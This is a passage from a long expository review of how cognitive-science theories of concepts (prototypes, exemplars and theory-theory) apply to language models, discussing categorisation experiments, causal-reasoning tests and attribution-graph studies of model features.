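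Networks often learn spaces like this because their training rewards it. AlexNet and DenseNet had to arrange photographs so that flat boundaries in the last layer would separate the categories, and Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that this favours prototypes. They point out that the prototype and exemplar models also tied on raw pixels and edges, which don't come from such training. But those spaces predicted people's choices poorly, so a tie there is less informative.

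Networks can also form clusters without labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled handwritten digits, for which it learned 500 prototypes, and found that assuming prototypes led it to separate the digits more clearly. How much this helped with later classification depended on how simple the boundaries between categories were. They also warn that the clusters may not match the categories people have in mind. For example, a network might separate blue backgrounds from green ones instead of deer from horses.

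### Sorting objects by a language model's hidden states

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, ran a similar comparison on Llama 3 70B. They gave the model pairs of descriptions and words, followed by a new description and an arrow, which prompted it to produce the matching word. They used the hidden state at the arrow as the model's representation of the object. The test covered 962 everyday objects from the THINGS database, in 23 categories such as animals and food.

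The researchers sorted each object in two ways, leaving it out of its own category each time. The prototype method chose the category with the closest average. The exemplar method chose the one with the highest support:

support for a category = average over its members of exp(−β·(1 − similarity))

β plays the role of the sensitivity c. The best value was 100, at which a member whose similarity is lower by 0.05 counts for less than 1 percent as much. The closest few objects therefore largely decided the result.

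With 48 example pairs in the prompt, sorting by prototype matched the human category labels in THINGSplus, an extension of the THINGS database, for 90.87 percent of objects. Sorting by exemplars matched them for 87.46 percent. With the original THINGS labels, the figures were 92.37 and 88.63 percent. Both methods did better with Llama's hidden states than with any of the older word representations that Xu and colleagues tried.

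The gap of 3.4 points, about 33 objects, is weak evidence for prototypes. The researchers, not Llama, sorted the objects, and they compared the results with fixed labels rather than individual people's varying choices. An average may also be a more reliable reference point simply because it smooths out the quirks of individual hidden states. Xu and colleagues conclude that the representations support categorisation under both views. Evidence about how people categorise would have to show which method makes the same mistakes they do.

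The high accuracy can coexist with the near-zero typicality correlations in language models because classifying a robin as a bird is easier than ranking it as more typical than a penguin. The prompts also differed. Shani and colleagues used only the sentence "This is a robin," while a definition such as "a small songbird with a red breast" would nearly state the category.

### A task with exceptions

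In 1998, the psychologists David Smith and John Paul Minda published a task designed to distinguish between the two theories. Thirty-two people learned to sort 14 six-letter nonsense words, such as "gafuzi" and "gyfuzi", into two groups. Each position in a word had two possible letters, so each word can be written as a string of six 0s and 1s.

| Category | Prototype | One letter away from the prototype | Exception |
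|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000000 | 100000, 010000, 001000, 000010, 000001 | 111101 |
| 2 | 111111 | 011111, 101111, 110111, 111011, 111110 | 000100 |

Each exception is one letter away from the other category's prototype, so a prototype model tends to get it wrong. No weighted sum of the letters can sort all 14 words correctly. Suppose each 1 adds the weight of its position to a word's score, and words above a threshold go in category 2. The words 111101 and 000010, both in category 1, together have one 1 in each position. So do 111011 and 000100, both in category 2, so the two pairs have the same total score. But correct sorting requires both words in the first pair to score below the threshold and both in the second pair to score above it, which is impossible if the totals are equal.

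A ReLU feature that took the letters as input would fail for the same reason. A network could still solve the task if its earlier layers combined the letters.

The GCM, the standard exemplar model, can learn the exceptions because each one perfectly matches its own stored copy. If every differing letter multiplies similarity by 0.1, the GCM puts 111101 in category 1 with a probability of 0.87. If the factor is 0.5, the probability drops to 0.42 because the word's resemblance to many members of category 2 outweighs the perfect match.

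Smith and Minda's participants sorted the words for ten blocks of 56 trials, with feedback after each answer. The prototype model fitted their choices better in the first five blocks, and the exemplar model fitted better later. People may learn the general pattern first and memorise the exceptions afterwards. Alternatively, they may store examples from the start and gradually distinguish them more sharply. This could also explain the early results, because the GCM gets the exceptions wrong when its sensitivity is low.

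Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, gave the same task to small transformers, the type of network most language models use. They had first trained these networks on thousands of different sorting problems, a method called meta-learning. The weights stayed fixed during the test, so a network could learn about the nonsense words only from the examples and answers in its context.

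One network trained on realistic problems written by Anthropic's language model Claude 2, such as sorting foods into healthy and unhealthy by their sodium, fat and protein. This network became more exemplar-like with practice, as people do, but the exemplar model already fitted it better than the prototype model from the second block. A network of the same design that trained on artificial problems with flat boundaries did not show this shift. The problems a network trains on can therefore affect which model fits it better.

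*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the two models fitted the first network equally well at the start. One sentence in the paper reverses the direction of the human shift, but the results section agrees with the original study that people begin with prototypes.

Jagadish and colleagues also tested Claude 2 directly, in 120 simulated runs. The prompt listed the earlier trials with their correct answers, then asked which group the next word belonged to. By their measure, Claude 2 was completely exemplar-based after the second block, much earlier than people were.

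This result may reflect how well Claude 2 learned the exceptions more than how it learned them. Of the two models, only the exemplar model can fit a perfect set of answers exactly, so any learner that gets every exception right will look exemplar-based, even if it follows a rule and remembers two exceptions to it. Jagadish and colleagues make the reverse point about two of their other networks, which looked more prototype-like late in the task and seemed unable to learn the exceptions. Claude 2 could also have found each repeated word in its prompt and copied the answer. New words, with no answer to copy, would test the exemplar account better.

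Another task the researchers gave Claude 2 does suggest that it relied on overall resemblance. The objects varied in size, colour and shape. In the "type 2" version, category membership depends on two of these properties together, so one category might contain everything that is small and black or big and white. In a replication, 96 people made fewer errors on type 2 (12.7 percent) than on types 3 and 4 (21.6 and 23.1 percent). Claude 2 made few errors on any version, but more on type 2 (5.2 percent) than on types 3 and 4 (4.0 and 3.7 percent).

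An exemplar model that weights all three properties equally also makes more errors on type 2 than on type 4, in which a category consists of one object and the three that each differ from it in one property. If each difference multiplies similarity by 0.2, the error rates are 28 and 21 percent. People probably find type 2 easier because they learn to ignore the irrelevant property.

Claude 2's answers also predicted individual people's choices less well than the network trained on realistic problems did. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers could get only Claude 2's answers, not its probabilities. The best-fitting model also varied from person to person. In a replication of Smith and Minda's task with 60 participants, the researchers estimated that the realistic network best fit about 32 percent of them, the GCM about 24 percent and a rule-based model about 20 percent.

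### Rules and resemblance

Other experiments test whether a learner follows a rule or relies on overall resemblance. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) gives an example in which green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", whatever their shape. In the partial-exposure condition, the learner sees green diamonds, purple diamonds and purple circles, and must then name a green circle. A learner that has learned that only colour matters will say "dax", while one that relies on resemblance will be unsure, because the green circle shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with some of the feps.

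A control condition leaves out the purple circles, so the learner has never seen a circle before the test. Both kinds of learner should then label the test item "dax". If adding the purple circles makes a learner less accurate, shape is affecting its answers. Dasgupta and colleagues measure exemplar-based generalisation by this drop in accuracy, and by this measure the standard neural networks they tested were exemplar-based.

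Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, adapted the experiment to compare two ways of learning. In one, a small transformer learned the categories during training, so the information was in its weights. In the other, the researchers trained it to learn new categories from labelled examples in its context, then gave it the partial-exposure examples there. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, with each half acting as one property.

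The transformer's learning from weights was completely rule-based, while its learning from context was completely exemplar-based. But after training on problems that required a rule, it used rules in context as well.

They also tested existing language models in context, using words for shapes and colours as the stimuli and nonsense words as the labels. A model with 70 billion weights was partly rule-based. Smaller models were less rule-based, and one with 1 billion weights was almost purely exemplar-based. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns, which larger models learn to exploit. They didn't test what these models had stored in their weights, because that would have required control over the training data.

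The pattern that Chan and colleagues found may depend on the type of network or the training data. The networks that Dasgupta and colleagues tested had also learned by changing their weights, but they were exemplar-based. We therefore can't conclude that networks in general keep rules or summaries in their weights and examples in their context.

"Exemplar-based" also has a weaker meaning in these experiments than in psychology. It means that a learner uses all the properties, which a prototype learner may do too. Suppose the two colours are one unit apart, the two shapes are one unit apart, and the learner has seen equal numbers of daxes and feps. With city-block distance, the models give these probabilities that the green circle is a dax:

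| Sensitivity | GCM | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| c = 5 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

With low sensitivity, the two models are almost indistinguishable. With high sensitivity, the prototype model looks nearly rule-based, because the average fep is purple and only half circular. The GCM would look rule-based too if it gave all its attention to colour. So Chan and colleagues have good evidence that the small transformer used one property in one case and both in the other, but not that it stored an average in its weights.

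### Attention as example retrieval

Transformers have a mechanism, called attention, that closely resembles the GCM. When the network processes a token, it computes a list of numbers called a query, q. Every token that it can draw on, including those earlier in the text, has a key, k, which the network compares with the query, and a value, v, which holds the information to pass on. The network computes:

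weight of token j = exp(q·kⱼ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(q·kᵢ/τ)

output = Σ (weight of token j) × vⱼ

Here τ is a constant that controls how strongly attention favours the best matches. The GCM's probability of choosing category A has the same form:

weight of example j = exp(−c·d(x, eⱼ)) ÷ Σ exp(−c·d(x, eᵢ))

probability of A = Σ (weight of example j) × yⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 if example j belongs to A and 0 if it does not. Both formulas average the stored items and give more weight to those that resemble the current one.

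Suppose a prompt contains two daxes and a fep, with scores q·k/τ of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values record only the labels, the output is 91 percent "dax".

Attention uses a dot product where the GCM uses a distance, but if all the keys have the same length, the attention weights equal those of a GCM with Gaussian similarity and c = 1/(2τ). This follows from the earlier expansion of squared distance. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) similarly compares a simplified form of attention with Gaussian kernel regression, a statistical method that also averages known cases, weighted by their similarity to a new one.

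Psychologists' models of memory contain the same formula. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory Search* (2025) describes a model of how people recall a list of words. The model stores each word with the mental context in which the person met it. The probability of recalling a word depends on the exponential of the dot product between its stored context and the current context, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all the words on the list.

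The resemblance has limits. A language model learns how to compute queries, keys and values, and it uses them for grammar and many other tasks besides categorization. It also has many attention heads in each layer, and later layers process what those heads retrieve.

Attention can also produce prototypes. If several examples of a category get equal weights, the output is the average of their values, and a later layer could compare a new item with that average. The formula shows that a transformer can retrieve individual examples, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does so in a particular task. For instance, a researcher could prevent the model from attending to one example and see whether its answers change only for similar items.

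### From choices to features

None of these studies fitted a prototype or exemplar model to the activation of a single feature. Battleday et al. and Xu et al. used whole hidden states, and the others used the network's answers. An answer depends on many features and on attention, so a network could give exemplar-like answers even if none of its features stored an example.

In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) similarly warn against equating a person's or animal's correct judgement of a new case with one particular mechanism. The learner may have formed a summary while learning, or may have kept separate memories and combined them only when an answer was needed. Taylor and colleagues argue that both mechanisms probably exist.

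Both could easily exist in one language model. Suppose a prompt states that "gafuzi" belongs to group U, and the model must then sort "gyfuzi". Attention might find the similar word and copy its label, which would activate a feature for the letter U. Across many words, that feature's activation would follow the GCM closely. But its input weights would contain nothing about gafuzi, because the example would be stored in the hidden states of the earlier tokens.

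A bird feature is different, because most of the model's information about birds comes from training. The model can't attend to its training texts, so they can influence it only through the weights. The weights may hold more than summaries, though, since language models can also memorise particular passages.

A researcher could test a bird feature more directly by recording its activation on many birds and fitting the prototype and exemplar models to those activations. Both models would need a description of the birds that is separate from the hidden states the feature takes as input, perhaps one based on people's similarity judgements. The feature's activation is by construction a weighted sum of the values in those hidden states, so a good fit based on them would reveal little.

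An exemplar model also needs a list of the stored examples, which nobody has for a large language model's training data. A researcher could avoid this problem by training two copies of a small model on known texts, adding many mentions of one invented, very unusual bird to the second copy's texts. If the feature works like a set of exemplars, its activation should rise mainly for birds that resemble the invented one. If it works like a prototype, the extra mentions should shift the average slightly and change the activation a little for birds of every kind.

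## Behavioural tests of causal and explanatory knowledge in language models

The theory-theory has no agreed formula to fit to category judgements, so researchers test it by looking for behaviour that similarity alone would not produce. Hidden causes should outweigh appearance, as they do for the older children who hear Keil's raccoon story. Properties that cause others should also count for more than the properties they cause, a pattern psychologists call the causal status effect. For example, people might be told that the birds of an invented species eat a berry that turns their feathers blue. They should then judge a brown bird that eats the berry to be a better member of the species than a blue bird that doesn't, although each lacks one property. Finally, explanations should guide guesses about new cases. Someone who learns that a fruit contains a certain chemical should expect to find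 it in animals that eat the fruit, however little the animals resemble the fruit.

Language models are easy to test for such behaviour because the original experiments mostly consisted of short stories and questions. Many of the results date from 2023 and concern models now obsolete, so they are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved.

### Mops, pencils and whistles

HIPE is a theory about artefacts, proposed by Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman. The letters stand for an object's history, the intentions of the people involved, the object's physical structure, and the events of its use. An object's history affects its structure, and a user's goal affects what they do with the object. The object's structure and the user's actions together produce the outcome. If people think about artefacts in this way, the earlier causes should matter less once they know the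 later ones. For example, someone who knows that a stick has thick cloth on one end can judge whether it will soak up water without knowing how the cloth got there.

Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, gave two OpenAI models the stories that Chaigneau and colleagues had given to people in 2004. In the baseline mop story, Jane makes an object for wiping up spilled water, a bundle of thick cloth on a four-foot stick. Later, John looks for something to wipe up a spill, picks up the object and presses the cloth against the water. Each of the other versions changes one part of the story:

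| Part changed | New version |
|---|---|
| History | The cloth gets stuck to the stick by accident while Jane is clearing out the attic |
| Structure | The stick has plastic bags on the end instead of cloth |
| Goal | John is looking for food and picks up the object without thinking |
| Action | John presses the bare wooden end against the water |

There were similar stories about a pencil and a whistle. After each one, people rated on a seven-point scale whether John had probably wiped up the spill, whether the story illustrated the function of a mop, and whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop. For the first two questions, changing the structure or the action lowered the ratings much more than changing the history or the goal. For the question about the name, structure mattered most, which makes sense because holding a mop the wrong way up doesn't change what it is.

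GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern, including the special role of structure in naming, and had a rank correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. In a second experiment, changing both the history and the goal lowered GPT-4's ratings more than changing either alone, as it had for people.

GPT-3 did worse than its correlation of 0.81 suggests. That figure comes from yes-or-no answers, because the model couldn't use the rating scale competently. HIPE predicts that structure will matter more than history, and action more than goal, for each of the three questions. GPT-3's answers agreed with only four of these six predictions, and guessing would get three right on average. It also treated the three questions as nearly the same, with correlations of at least 0.93 between them, while people's naming judgements correlated at only 0.64 and 0.60 with their other answers. Yet when Musker and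 Pavlick asked GPT-3 simple questions about the objects, it got 13 out of 15 right, and correctly said that a mop made of unabsorbent material would not work. It seems to have had many of the relevant facts without weighing them as people do when judging a story.

The human results also complicate the causal status effect. History and goals come earliest in the causal chain, but people gave them the least weight. Perhaps the earliest cause matters most when it is a hidden essence, and much less when a story has already described all its effects. Researchers seem to have paid little attention to the causal status effect in language models, and the HIPE study may be the closest thing to a test of it.

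Three objects are a small sample, and one of the stories has a flaw. In the whistle story, the action is supposed to fail because a man whispers his dog's name into the object instead of blowing into it. GPT-3 answered that the dog would probably come, which is reasonable. Musker and Pavlick are also reluctant to infer that GPT-4 thinks about mops as people do. Psychologists generally assume that passing such tests requires concepts grounded in physical experience. If a model trained on text can pass them, the tests may not measure that grounding in people either.

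### Transformed animals and objects

Many theory-theorists believe that people are essentialists about animals, meaning that they assume something inside a raccoon makes it a raccoon, even if they can't say what. Psychologists detect this assumption through judgements that would make little sense without it. *childhood essentialism* (2025) compares this to how astronomers detect a planet around a distant star through its pull on the star.

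In *You are what you're for* (2023), Zhang, She and colleagues looked for such judgements in GPT-3 and in BLOOM, a large open model, first by repeating published studies. On Keil's transformation study, an early version of GPT-3 gave the majority human answer 49 percent of the time. It reached 91 percent on a study in which an animal came to look and act like another, but similarity also predicts the human answer in that study.

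The researchers then wrote new stories for a stronger version of GPT-3. In one, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. Afterwards the thing looks like a chicken, but it produces no eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. Changing a thing's purpose in this way raised the share of answers calling it a new thing by an estimated 80 percentage points, while changing its appearance raised it by only 11. In a second experiment, changing what the thing was made of raised the share by 46 points, and changing its appearance raised it by 26. When the stories included all three kinds of information, purpose mattered most and appearance least, but for clouds, soil and other non-living natural things, purpose mattered only slightly more than material. BLOOM's answers showed much weaker effects and were often unclear.

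A prototype theorist could object that GPT-3 relied on the properties that best distinguish one category from another. Zhang and colleagues reply that transformation stories are the classic test of essentialism, and that GPT-3 passed it. This reply is not very convincing for these stories, because the researchers asked GPT-3 what each thing was for and used its most frequent answer as the purpose. They therefore compared appearance with a property that GPT-3 already associated strongly with the category. A prototype of a chicken that gave heavy weight to producing eggs would lead to the same answers.

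Keil's own stories are harder to explain that way, since the animal ends up looking and smelling like a skunk. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, gave two of them to GPT-4. GPT-4 answered that the altered raccoon was still a raccoon because its genetic makeup had not changed, but it accepted that a coffeepot had become a bird feeder. Older children make the same distinction between animals and artefacts. GPT-3.5 called the animal both a skunk and a raccoon. These are single answers to famous examples, though, and Han and colleagues warn that the models had probably seen the examples in training.

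### Reasoning about competing causes

Invented causal systems make it harder for a model to rely on remembered answers. Many tests use a system in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect, as flu and hay fever can each cause a runny nose. Someone with a runny nose may well have flu. Learning that they have hay fever makes flu less likely, an inference known as explaining away, because the hay fever already accounts for the symptom.

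A common formula for such systems is

probability of the effect = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ

Here n is the number of causes present, m is the strength of each cause, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. With b = 0.1 and m = 0.8, the effect has a probability of 0.10 with no causes, 0.82 with one and 0.96 with both. Suppose that flu and hay fever each have a 50 percent chance of being present before symptoms are considered. If a person has a runny nose but no hay fever, the probability of flu is 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.10), or 0.89. If the person also has hay fever, the probability of flu falls to 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.82), or 0.54.

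Explaining away is a useful test because simple association predicts the opposite. Flu and hay fever are both associated with runny noses, so a learner that relied only on association would tend to treat each as a sign of the other.

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four language models questions that 48 undergraduates had answered for an earlier study. In one story, urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away, meaning that they judged one cause of an observed effect less likely when the other was present, and they did so more strongly than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro judged each cause more likely when the other was present, as an associative learner would. All four models also seemed to use what they already knew about the topics. In a causal model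 fitted to their answers, the strengths of the two causes differed by at least 0.45, compared with 0.12 for people.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models and added versions in which random strings of characters replaced the meaningful names. Most models explained away much more strongly than people, who lowered their estimate of one cause by only about 10 percentage points when the other was present. Most models also treated the two causes as independent when the prompt gave no information about the effect, while people tended to think that one made the other more likely. Irrelevant sentences in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, but step-by-step reasoning mostly restored it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable model, and its answers hardly changed across all eight versions of the test.

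The results with random strings are good evidence that these models can use a causal structure without knowing anything about its subject. But the prompt supplies that structure, whereas the theory-theory is about causal knowledge that people already have when they think about birds or flu. There are also no human answers for the random-string versions.

Dettki and colleagues found that people allow more than language models do for causes that nobody has mentioned, so a model that follows the stated causes more strictly is not thinking more like a human. A psychological model called the mutation sampler offers another possible explanation for people's weak explaining away. In it, a reasoner imagines a few possible states of the system, starting from one in which everything is present or everything is absent. These starting points are the system's prototypes, and stopping early biases the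 answers towards them. In the 2025 study, the sampler improved the fit for people and for every language model except GPT-4o, so even human causal reasoning may depend partly on prototypes.

### Extending a property to new cases

In a property induction task, people learn that one category has an unfamiliar property and judge whether another has it too. For example, they are more willing to extend a property to all birds from robins than from penguins. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) also tested language models on this task, using statements such as "robins can dax", and concluded that human-like category knowledge was hard for such models to acquire from text alone.

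Han and colleagues later compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 110 people on 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. GPT-3.5 did poorly. Like people, GPT-4 chose arguments from similar and typical category members, and it usually chose arguments with more evidence. But similarity can account for most of these effects, so they give little support to the theory-theory.

GPT-4 failed most clearly on arguments where an extra fact makes the conclusion less likely. Suppose you are told that flies have a property and must judge whether bees have it. Learning that orangutans also have it may weaken the case, because a helpful informant who wanted to tell you about insects would not have mentioned orangutans. People often reason this way, but GPT-4 preferred the argument with the extra fact in all three domains.

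Han and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on some examples in which causal relations and similarity support different answers. GPT-4 judged that monkeys were more likely to share a property with bananas than with mice, and explained that monkeys eat bananas. Like people, it also judged that a property shared by fleas and butterflies was more likely to extend to sparrows than one shared by fleas and dogs, but its explanation was the false claim that birds are more closely related to insects than to mammals.

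In four other examples, people disregard overall similarity because they can see why a property would occur. If poodles can bite through wire, German shepherds almost certainly can. The same fact about Dobermanns is weaker evidence, because Dobermanns are strong dogs. GPT-4 chose the Dobermanns as the stronger evidence because they are more like German shepherds, and it also followed overall similarity in the other three examples. These were again single answers from a 2023 model, but they test the theory-theory more directly than the 792 pairs do.

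### Exceptions and changed conditions

A person who knows why airplanes are fast also knows that an airplane with a broken engine may not be. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested whether language models make such adjustments. They used 199 pairs of a category and a property, and measured how strongly a model expected the property after different phrases:

gap = ln p(property) − ln p(most probable word)

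Suppose after "Airplanes are", a model gives "fast" a probability of 0.1 and its most probable next word 0.4. The gap is ln(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. A gap of zero would mean "fast" was the most probable word.

The gap should be closest to zero for airplanes with strong engines, followed by airplanes in general. Red airplanes should score about the same as airplanes in general, airplanes with broken engines should score lower, and "slow airplanes" should score lowest. Mun and colleagues tested each step of this order in ten Pythia models, which have from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and in two OLMo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

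| Comparison | How often models got it right |
|---|---|
| Airplanes at least about as high as red airplanes | 71.4% for the smallest Pythia model, up to 95.5% for larger ones |
| Strong engines above airplanes in general | 81.9% for the smallest Pythia model, 49.7% for the largest OLMo model |
| Red airplanes above broken engines | 44.7–58.3% |
| Broken engines above slow airplanes | 10.1–24.1% |

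Guessing would be right half the time. Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details but no better at using relevant ones. In the last comparison, models usually gave "fast" a higher probability after "Slow airplanes are" than after a phrase about broken engines. Perhaps the word "slow" makes other words about speed more probable, even when they contradict it.

These models had been trained only to continue text, and their next-word probabilities may underestimate their knowledge. For example, "grounded" is a sensible way to finish a sentence about airplanes with broken engines, but the measure does not count it as correct. The results are therefore compatible with the strong causal reasoning in the 2026 collider tests, where models answered direct questions, often after reasoning step by step.

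Mun and colleagues also trained a 68-million-weight model from scratch on children's stories, to which they added sentences about two invented categories, including fast things called pezzdens. When the sentences just repeated that a category had its property, the model gave the property a higher probability under favourable conditions only 3 percent of the time. This rose to 62 percent when the sentences described conditions under which the property did or didn't hold, but the model's success rate at ignoring irrelevant details fell from 90 to 35 percent. A mixture of sentence types gave the best overall score, which was only 51 percent.

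### Covariation or a theory

These experiments suggest that the way text describes a category affects whether a model treats the category's properties as depending on conditions. This fits the argument of the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, in their book *Semantic Cognition* (2004), that a neural network can behave as if it held a theory when it has only learned which properties vary together. Like the simpler network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, theirs learned to predict the properties of items such as canaries, and it learned the strongest patterns first. Wings, feathers and flight tend to occur together, so examples of many different birds push the network's weights in the same direction, and the network comes to rely more heavily on such groups of properties than on properties that vary independently.

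This may answer Murphy and Medin's question about where the weights on properties come from. Among foods, colour correlates with taste and ripeness, but among toys it correlates with almost no other property. A network that learns about both should learn to treat colour as important for foods and unimportant for toys, without any belief about why.

The same explanation could apply to a language model's answer about the raccoon. Writers usually go on calling an animal by its old name after someone has shaved, dyed or dressed it up, but they may well call a coffeepot a feeder once someone has cut it open and filled it with birdseed. A model could learn from such texts that origin predicts an animal's name and current use predicts an artefact's. It would then pass Keil's test without assuming that raccoons have an essence.

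Critics reply that covariation does not show what causes what. A fever and a rash may occur together because one causes the other, or because a virus causes both. Someone who knows only how often they occur together can't tell whether lowering the fever will clear the rash. In a 2008 commentary, Gary Marcus and Frank Keil also objected that the simulations were too loosely constrained and left out too much to explain human concepts.

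Defenders of the network account can answer that learners also observe what happens when people act. Text contains many reports of treatments and repairs, so a model can learn that rashes often remain after a drug has lowered a fever. But the more a network learns about the results of actions, the harder it is to deny that it has a theory. If it could predict the effects of unfamiliar treatments as well as a doctor can, the only remaining disagreement might be whether a theory has to consist of explicit beliefs.

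A test could change only the causal story while keeping the covariation between features the same. Suppose two texts describe an invented animal that usually has thick blood and a slow heartbeat, with the same frequencies in both.

| Question | Thick blood slows the heart | A slow heart thickens the blood |
|---|---|---|
| A drug thins the blood. Does the heart speed up? | Yes | No |
| A pacemaker speeds up the heart. Does the blood get thinner? | No | Yes |
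| Which missing property makes an animal a worse example? | Thick blood | Slow heartbeat |

The last row tests the causal status effect. A learner that used only the frequencies would give the same answers for both versions. Current models would probably get the first two rows right, since they handle invented causes well. But a defender of the covariation account could say that the models had learned general patterns in how people write about causes.

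Training a small model from scratch, as Mun and colleagues did, would give researchers more control over the training text. They could leave out causal words and include reports of people changing one property and observing the other. After training on many categories described this way, researchers would give the model a new category with only one such report. If the model correctly predicted the effects of other changes, and which property mattered more for membership, it would have learned something more general than a separate association for each category. If it needed a new report for every prediction, the result would favour the covariation account.

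### From answers to features

A model could pass all these tests without having any feature that contains causal knowledge, because its answers, like its category judgements, depend on the whole network. A model that reasons step by step also writes down intermediate conclusions and uses them as input. It might write that hay fever already explains the runny nose, and then lower its estimate for flu because of that sentence, even if its flu feature only responds to mentions of flu.

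Conversely, a model could fail the poodle example even though some of its features carried information about the strength of dogs' jaws, because later layers did not use that information to answer the question. Researchers need interventions such as steering to find out which parts of a network an answer depends on.

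## Interventions on features and the location of causal knowledge

When a language model produces a sensible diagnosis, its causal knowledge could be in a single feature, in the links between features, or in parts of the network that features don't describe. Researchers can narrow down the location by tracing how features affect one another and then changing some of them. But they use "causal" in several senses, and it is easy to mistake evidence for a claim in one sense for evidence in another.

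### Three claims about causation

Suppose a model reads a sentence about smoke and predicts the word "fire". Someone who says that causation is at work in its features could mean any of these things:

- The smoke feature has causes and effects inside the model. The word "smoke" activates it, and it makes "fire" more probable.
- Some feature represents causation. It might be active whenever a text describes one thing producing another, whether the text is about fires or diseases.
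- The links between features mirror causal relations in the world. A link from fire to smoke would then differ systematically from a link from smoke to fire.

If researchers suppress the smoke feature and the model becomes less likely to output "fire", they have shown that the feature has an effect inside the model. But this link runs from smoke to fire, whereas in the world fires cause smoke, so even a strong link can run against the causal direction.

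The theory-theory requires information about what causes what, and a list of active features may not supply it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, a system could represent either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, active features for smoke, fire and causation would fit both "fire causes smoke" and "smoke causes fire". Chalmers also suggests that a network would hold a belief in its activations while using it and in its weights the rest of the time. If so, most causal knowledge is in the weights, and researchers will see it in activations only when a prompt makes the network use it.

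### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a model to its next token on one prompt, with arrows for their effects on one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. They train a transcoder. Besides attention, most layers of a language model contain an MLP, which processes each token's hidden state separately. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features read the hidden state and predict what the MLPs will add to it.
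2. They run the model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning all the attention weights, which they then hold fixed. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
3. They calculate each arrow by multiplying the source feature's activation by the weight of its link to the target. The arrows into a feature add up to its weighted sum, which determines its activation.
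4. They remove the parts that matter little to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20 percent.
5. They group related features by hand and label the groups.
6. They suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

For example, suppose a pregnancy feature with an activation of 6 is linked to a diagnosis feature with a weight of 0.5, and a headache feature with an activation of 4 is linked to the same diagnosis feature with a weight of 0.1. They contribute 3 and 0.4 to the diagnosis feature's weighted sum. Removing the pregnancy feature would reduce the sum from 3.4 to 0.4, which might be too low to activate the diagnosis feature.

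The last step is necessary because the transcoder may produce the same result as the model through a different computation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, includes a similar check because a graph can be internally consistent and still give wrong predictions about the original model.

### Tracing a diagnosis

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask her about.

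The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features that respond to the word and to discussions of the condition were active. Their strongest input by far came from pregnancy features, followed by blood-pressure features, while the other symptoms contributed weakly. The preeclampsia features then activated features for visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, which could also explain some of the symptoms, were active too.

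Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for associated symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features affected the answer. The new answer is more informative than a wrong or garbled one would have been, because it fits the other diagnosis the model had been representing.

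### A common cause or a set of associations

The graph resembles a doctor's reasoning from effects to a common cause. A disease that would explain the high blood pressure and the liver results would also explain blurred vision, so it makes sense to ask about it. Someone who only matched symptoms to other symptoms would not need an intermediate diagnosis.

But the arrows don't show which way causation runs in the world. Pregnancy is a precondition of preeclampsia and high blood pressure is one of its effects, yet the same kind of arrow leads from both to the preeclampsia features. The graph summary also lacks the steps that would explain the disease. According to the Monarch Initiative's page on preeclampsia, damage to the lining of the blood vessels is a comparatively well-supported part of the mechanism, but what triggers it varies and is still uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues mention no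 features for the placenta or blood vessels in this case, though they stress that their account is partial.

A weighted sum can even be the right calculation for a common cause. If a disease's symptoms are independent of one another once we know whether the patient has it, then

log odds of disease = log prior odds + Σ log(P(symptom if diseased) ÷ P(symptom if not))

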